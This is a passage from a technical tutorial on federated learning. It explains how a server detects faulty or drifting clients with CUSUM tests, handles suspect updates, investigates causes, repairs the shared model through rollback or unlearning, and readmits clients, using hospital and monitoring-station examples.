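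With an average of 465 rounds between false alarms, the server would raise about 215 of them in 100,000 checks. These come from two sums, one that tracks rises in loss and one that tracks falls. If only rises matter, the server can drop the second sum and halve the number of false alarms to about 107. Raising h to 9.7 would then reduce that number to about one, according to a standard approximation, but the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation would grow from 10 rounds to 20. Raising h prevents many false alarms for relatively little added delay, because the delay grows in proportion to h while the time between false alarms grows exponentially.

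These figures assume that scores in different rounds are independent and that the server knows μ and σ exactly, but neither is likely. A client trains on much the same data each round, and the server may have only 20 healthy rounds from which to estimate μ, which gives a standard error of 0.22σ. If the estimate is too low by that much, false alarms at h = 5 come about every 170 rounds instead of every 930. An operator should test the threshold on past rounds without known faults before relying on it.

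Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and López García suggest that some systems don't need to check for drift every round. Checking every tenth round removes 90% of the false alarms, but if the test still needs ten checks to detect a mild fault, detection takes 100 rounds.

### What a faulty client contributes before the alarm

If a client has 5% of the weight in the average and sends about the same update each round, its updates over ten rounds move the shared model half as far (10 × 0.05 = 0.5) as one of them would if the server applied it alone.

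Other clients usually undo part of this. Suppose 20 equal monitoring stations have settled at the correct weight of 2 when one starts to record asthma counts 20% too high, which makes its own best weight 2.4. Each round is one gradient step with a step size of 0.1. Over the ten rounds before the alarm, the faulty station's updates raise the shared weight by a total of 0.020 and the other stations' updates lower it by 0.007, so it ends at 2.013. Without an alarm it would eventually settle at 2.02, so about two thirds of the error is already present when the alarm goes off. With the 20-round delay, 88% would be.

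In this example, the alarm prevents little of the error and is useful mainly because it lets someone repair the fault. The harm may be greater if the client is the only hospital that screens younger women.

### When the baseline follows the fault

Operators may want to update μ regularly because clients' data change for good reasons. The baseline then adapts to slow faults too.

Suppose a drifting sensor raises a station's score by 0.02 standard deviations per round. With a fixed baseline, the score reaches k = 0.5 after 25 rounds. S then grows by 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and so on, and exceeds 5 after another 22 rounds. Ignoring noise, the alarm sounds at round 47.

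If the server instead uses the average of the previous ten rounds as μ, this average is 5.5 rounds behind. The shift appears to be 0.02 × 5.5 = 0.11, however long the drift lasts. That is less than k, so S does not tend to rise. After 250 rounds, the score is five standard deviations above where it started, but an alarm would still occur only by chance.

FedDrift, the method Jothimurugesan and colleagues propose for concept drift, can miss gradual drift. It signals drift when a client's loss on new data exceeds its loss at the previous time step by more than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.04, a loss that rises by 0.03 at every step never triggers it. Jothimurugesan and colleagues chose a basic test for simplicity and recommend a better one for production. ShiftEx, by Bhope, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2025), in *Shift Happens*, also compares each period's data with the period before,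 although they describe gradual drift as a series of small shifts that accumulate.

A safer baseline uses data from just after the client passed its sensor and label checks. The operator should change this baseline only after someone has explained why the data changed. A second test with a moving baseline can run in parallel to catch sudden faults.

### Holding back a suspect update

After an alarm, the server needs a rule for handling the client's updates while someone investigates. Most alarms may be false, so limiting harm to honest clients matters as much as protecting the shared model.

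In **delayed merging**, the server stores a client's update and adds it only if the investigation clears the client. By then, the update may no longer fit the model. Suppose the best weight for an ordinary monitoring station's data is 2. If the station trains fully when the shared weight is 1, it sends an update of +1. If the shared weight has reached 1.9 by the time the station is cleared, the right update is +0.1, so the stored one is ten times too large. The server could discard it and request a new one, but an honest client would then lose its influence on the rounds in between.

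**A trial aggregate** is a version of the next shared model that the server tests before releasing it. The server can average the updates with and without the suspect client, then compare how the two models perform on each class in the reference data. An honest client loses nothing if it passes, but it may fail because the reference data don't include patients like its own. FedDebug, by Gill and colleagues, lets a developer inspect the partly averaged model as each client's update is added. Under secure aggregation, the server can test only the sum of the group's updates, so if the test fails, every client in the group loses its work for that round. At a 1% false-alarm rate, false alarms would cause this loss in about five of 500 rounds.

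**Reduced weight** keeps the client in the average but limits its effect. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) lowers a client's weight for several rounds when the loss it reports departs from its usual trend. The paper tested this on a client that manipulated its reported loss, which an honest client with a bad sensor wouldn't do. With 200 clients, a 1% false-alarm rate and a penalty lasting five rounds, about ten honest clients would have reduced weight at any time. The FedNS results described earlier suggest that reducing weight often loses less accuracy than leaving suspect clients out.

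**Quarantine** removes the client from the average. Thakur et al. (2024), in *Anomalous Client Detection in Federated Learning*, bar anomalous clients from further participation and report that training converges 50% earlier. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) also excludes flagged clients from future rounds. Its test groups clients by their scores over several rounds and flags none if they all fall into one group, which is an advantage over rules that always remove a client.

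Permanent exclusion removes many honest clients when false alarms are common. If each honest client has a 1% chance of a false alarm per round, half are excluded after 69 rounds, and only one or two of 200 remain after 500. CUSUM with h = 5, watching only for rises, would still exclude about 40% of honest clients over 500 rounds. A quarantine should therefore end on a set date unless someone finds a reason to extend it. During quarantine, the client can keep training on the current shared model and sending updates, which the server scores but does not use.

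### Finding the cause

An investigation can go through the possible causes in an order that keeps one fault from confusing the next test:

1. **Repeat the computation.** A different result on another machine usually points to the processor. The check needs no expert.
2. **Test the sensor.** This comes before any relabelling because an expert can't reliably grade images from a bad detector.
3. **Relabel a sample.** The sample should include cases from before and after the alarm.
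4. **Ask whether the world has changed.** The client looks for evidence outside the training data, such as a new screening policy, a different referral contract or a change in patients' ages.

Passing the first three tests doesn't prove that the change is real, since a processor may err only occasionally and the relabelled sample may be too small. An independent record that explains both the date and the direction of the change is much stronger evidence. For example, if a hospital lowered its breast screening age to 40 in March, its images should include more dense breasts from then on, mainly among the newly eligible women.

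If alarms sound for many clients in the same week, it is quicker to look for a shared cause first. The clients may have received the same scanner software or grading manual, or the server's reference data may have changed.

A repair can also set off an alarm. If a station's sensor had a gain of 1.2 from the first round, the baseline comes from faulty scores, and the score will jump when a technician corrects the gain. Bhope and colleagues give sensor recalibration as an example of a sudden shift and sensor wear as an example of gradual drift. A detector that compares two periods only measures that the data changed, so the investigator needs the maintenance log to tell which readings were wrong.

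Annotation drift can occur when a hospital adopts a new edition of the grading manual. The operator can then either convert all the labels to one edition or record which edition each label follows.

### Separate models for real change

When a change is real but affects only some clients, one shared model may not suit every client. The monitoring station with an older population needs a weight of 3, while most stations need 2. If age explains the difference, adding it to the model's inputs may be the simplest solution. Otherwise, the server can train several models and match each client to one.

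FedDrift does this automatically. At each time step, every client tests all the existing models on its new data and uses the one with the lowest loss. If even that loss has risen by more than the threshold since the last step, the client starts a model of its own. The server then looks for models it can merge. With Lᵢⱼ as the loss of model i on the data of model j's clients, the distance between two models is

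D(i, j) = max(Lᵢⱼ − Lᵢᵢ, Lⱼᵢ − Lⱼⱼ, 0)

The server merges the closest pair of models and repeats this until the distance between every pair is at least the threshold. It tries again at each time step, because two new models for the same condition may become similar only after more training.

Jothimurugesan and colleagues tested FedDrift on real changes in satellite images of buildings and land use. In Africa, single-unit homes became more common around 2014 and places of worship less common. A model trained on images from all regions was then 48% accurate in Africa and 66% accurate elsewhere. FedDrift moved Africa to a model first created for Oceania, and later gave it a separate model. Over all regions and years, FedDrift was 64.8% accurate, compared with 58.9% for the best existing method in the main comparison and 61.8% for FedDrift-Eager, their simpler version.

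The same procedure also preserves errors. The three kinds of monitoring station have best weights of 2 (ordinary), 2.4 (inflated counts) and 3 (older population). If each kind trains its own model, the inflated-count model is 0.08 from the ordinary model and the older-population model is 0.5 from it. With a threshold of 0.04, all three models stay separate. The older population gets correct predictions, but the station with inflated counts gets a model that predicts 20% too many asthma visits. Its loss on that station's records is zero, so the alarm stops although nobody has fixed the counts. If a second station made the same error, FedDrift would merge the two stations' models and train the wrong model on more data.

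For one test, Jothimurugesan and colleagues created "concepts" by swapping the labels of two handwritten digits at some clients, much as a faulty export script might. FedDrift reached 93.8% accuracy and a single model reached 83.0%, but the test labels had the same swaps, so a model that learned the swapped labels would count as a success. The researchers say they assume all observed drift should count, and that it may be better not to react to anomalies.

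*Classifier Clustering and Feature Alignment for Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2024) introduces a later method, FedCCFA, in which only the final layer of the network differs between clients. The server groups clients separately for each class, so a hospital that swaps categories (b) and (c) could still share the parts of that layer for (a) and (d) with the others. In the tests, three groups of clients each swapped a different pair of labels at round 100 of 200. The table shows final accuracy in per cent.

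| Method | Fashion-MNIST, 20 clients | Fashion-MNIST, 100 clients | CIFAR-10, 20 clients | CIFAR-10, 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean, no swaps | 90.6 | 90.2 | 78.6 | 74.1 |
| Plain mean | 67.8 | 68.2 | 61.0 | 58.2 |
| FedDrift | 79.0 | 87.8 | 48.2 | 57.3 |
| FedCCFA | 89.5 | 89.4 | 77.0 | 73.2 |

FedDrift did worse than the plain mean on CIFAR-10, probably because the clients had different mixes of classes, which makes their losses harder to compare. FedCCFA nearly matched the accuracy reached without swaps. But each client's test labels again followed the same rule as its training labels. The paper's motivating example is doctors who give different diagnoses for the same medical image. If the patient has only one disease, some of those diagnoses are wrong, and FedCCFA would learn to repeat them.

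*FedDAA* (2025) uses the technical term "real drift" when a client's P(Y|X) appears to have changed. A new export bug could trigger this report even if nothing had changed in the world. ShiftEx leaves changes in P(Y|X) aside because detecting them usually requires labelled data or expert knowledge.

Separate models do less harm when the fault is in the input and the labels are correct. The station with a gain of 1.2 would get a model with a weight of 1.667, which turns its inflated readings into accurate predictions. After a technician repairs the sensor, that model's predictions would be 17% too low until the station switches to another one.

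Isolation is still useful because it keeps a suspect client's updates away from the other clients. An operator can let the system create a new model automatically, but require the four-step investigation before anyone relies on that model's predictions or merges it with another model.

### Undoing the damage

After investigators confirm a fault, excluding the client prevents more harm, but its earlier updates remain in the model. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* describes retraining from scratch with the remaining clients as the ideal. The seven mammography hospitals took about 36 hours to train for 300 rounds, so retraining would take roughly another 36 hours.

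**Rollback** is faster. The server restores a model saved before the fault and repeats only the later rounds. Repeating 20 rounds would take the hospitals 2.4 hours, at about seven minutes per round.

It is hard to know when the fault began. In CUSUM, the last reading where S was zero gives a rough estimate, because S usually stays above zero after the fault begins. In the textbook example, that was the first reading, but the change came after the seventh, so rolling back to the first would repeat six readings unnecessarily. The estimate can also be too late, because a few low scores may return S to zero after the fault has begun. A date from the software or maintenance log is better, and without one the server should roll back further than the estimate.

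Saving the shared model after every round takes little space. A model with 10 million weights takes 40 megabytes in 32-bit numbers, so saving it for 500 rounds takes 20 gigabytes. Saving every update from 200 clients as well would take another 4 terabytes and create a privacy risk, and it is impossible under secure aggregation.

FedDebug saves each client's update because its repair depends on them. The developer steps back through the rounds to find where the trouble started, and FedDebug averages that round's saved client models again without the faulty one. Training then resumes from the corrected model. With 30 clients, saving the data raised the averaging time from 2.5 to 3.9 seconds in a round with about 132 seconds of training. Finding the faulty client took less than a second.

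Gill and colleagues measured the overhead of recording and diagnosis, but repeating the training takes much longer. With 50 clients, a round took about 280 seconds, so repeating ten rounds would take about 47 minutes. Clients also have to take part again, and Gill and colleagues warn that some may no longer have the data they used in earlier rounds.

**Federated unlearning** tries to produce the model that training would have reached without a client's data, with less work than retraining. Subtracting the client's past contributions doesn't give exactly that model. In the example of the 20 monitoring stations, the shared weight was 2.013 after ten rounds, and the faulty station had pushed it up by 0.020 in total. Subtracting that leaves 1.993, which is too low because the other stations had already corrected part of the error.

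Here subtraction halves the error, which saves about seven rounds of ordinary training without the faulty station. But if the fault had lasted 100 rounds, the station's pushes would add up to 0.191, while the error in the shared weight would be 0.02. Subtracting the pushes would leave a weight of 1.829 and make the error more than eight times as large. An unlearning method therefore also has to estimate how the other clients would have trained without the fault, for example by collecting some new updates from them.

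Continuing without the faulty client also works in this example, because each further round removes a tenth of the remaining error. A neural network may not recover as well, particularly on kinds of images that no other client has. Continuing makes sense when the fault was mild and other clients have similar data. Rollback is safer when the faulty client was the main source of data for some group of patients.

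Excluding the client from the repeated rounds may not be necessary. If a hospital's export script swapped categories (b) and (c), the hospital can swap them back in its records and take part with correct labels, which avoids losing its patients' data. Data from a detector that lost fine detail can't be corrected this way.

Before releasing the repaired model, the server should test it on each class and condition and compare it with the last version from before the fault. If hospitals have been using the faulty version, they need to know which dates and patients it may have affected.

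### Readmitting a client

FedDebug bars a faulty client from further training by default and leaves readmission to the developer. A client that passed the whole investigation can return at once. After a confirmed fault, these conditions are reasonable:

- The client has found and repaired the cause, and can show the evidence, such as a calibration result or a relabelled sample.
- It has corrected or removed the old records. A repaired sensor doesn't change last month's readings, and training on them would send the same fault again.
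- It has trained on the current shared model for several trial rounds, and its updates haven't made the model worse on the reference data for its own conditions.
- The operator has chosen a new baseline that excludes the faulty period.

By the formula used earlier for reference data, nine trial rounds are enough for a 90% chance of detecting a remaining shift of one standard deviation, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. This again assumes that the rounds are independent.

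The server should also monitor the client more closely after its return, in case the repair didn't work. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes a simple way to do this by restarting S at h/2 instead of zero. With h = 5, the average time to detect a remaining shift of one standard deviation falls from 10.4 rounds to 6.4, while the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 rounds to 430. If the client is healthy, S soon falls to zero and the test continues.

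Readmission shouldn't require the client's updates to resemble other clients' updates. The station with an older population would always fail that test, although its records are correct. For phones that take part only once, the operator can apply the same conditions to a firmware version, starting with a small random group of phones that have the corrected release.
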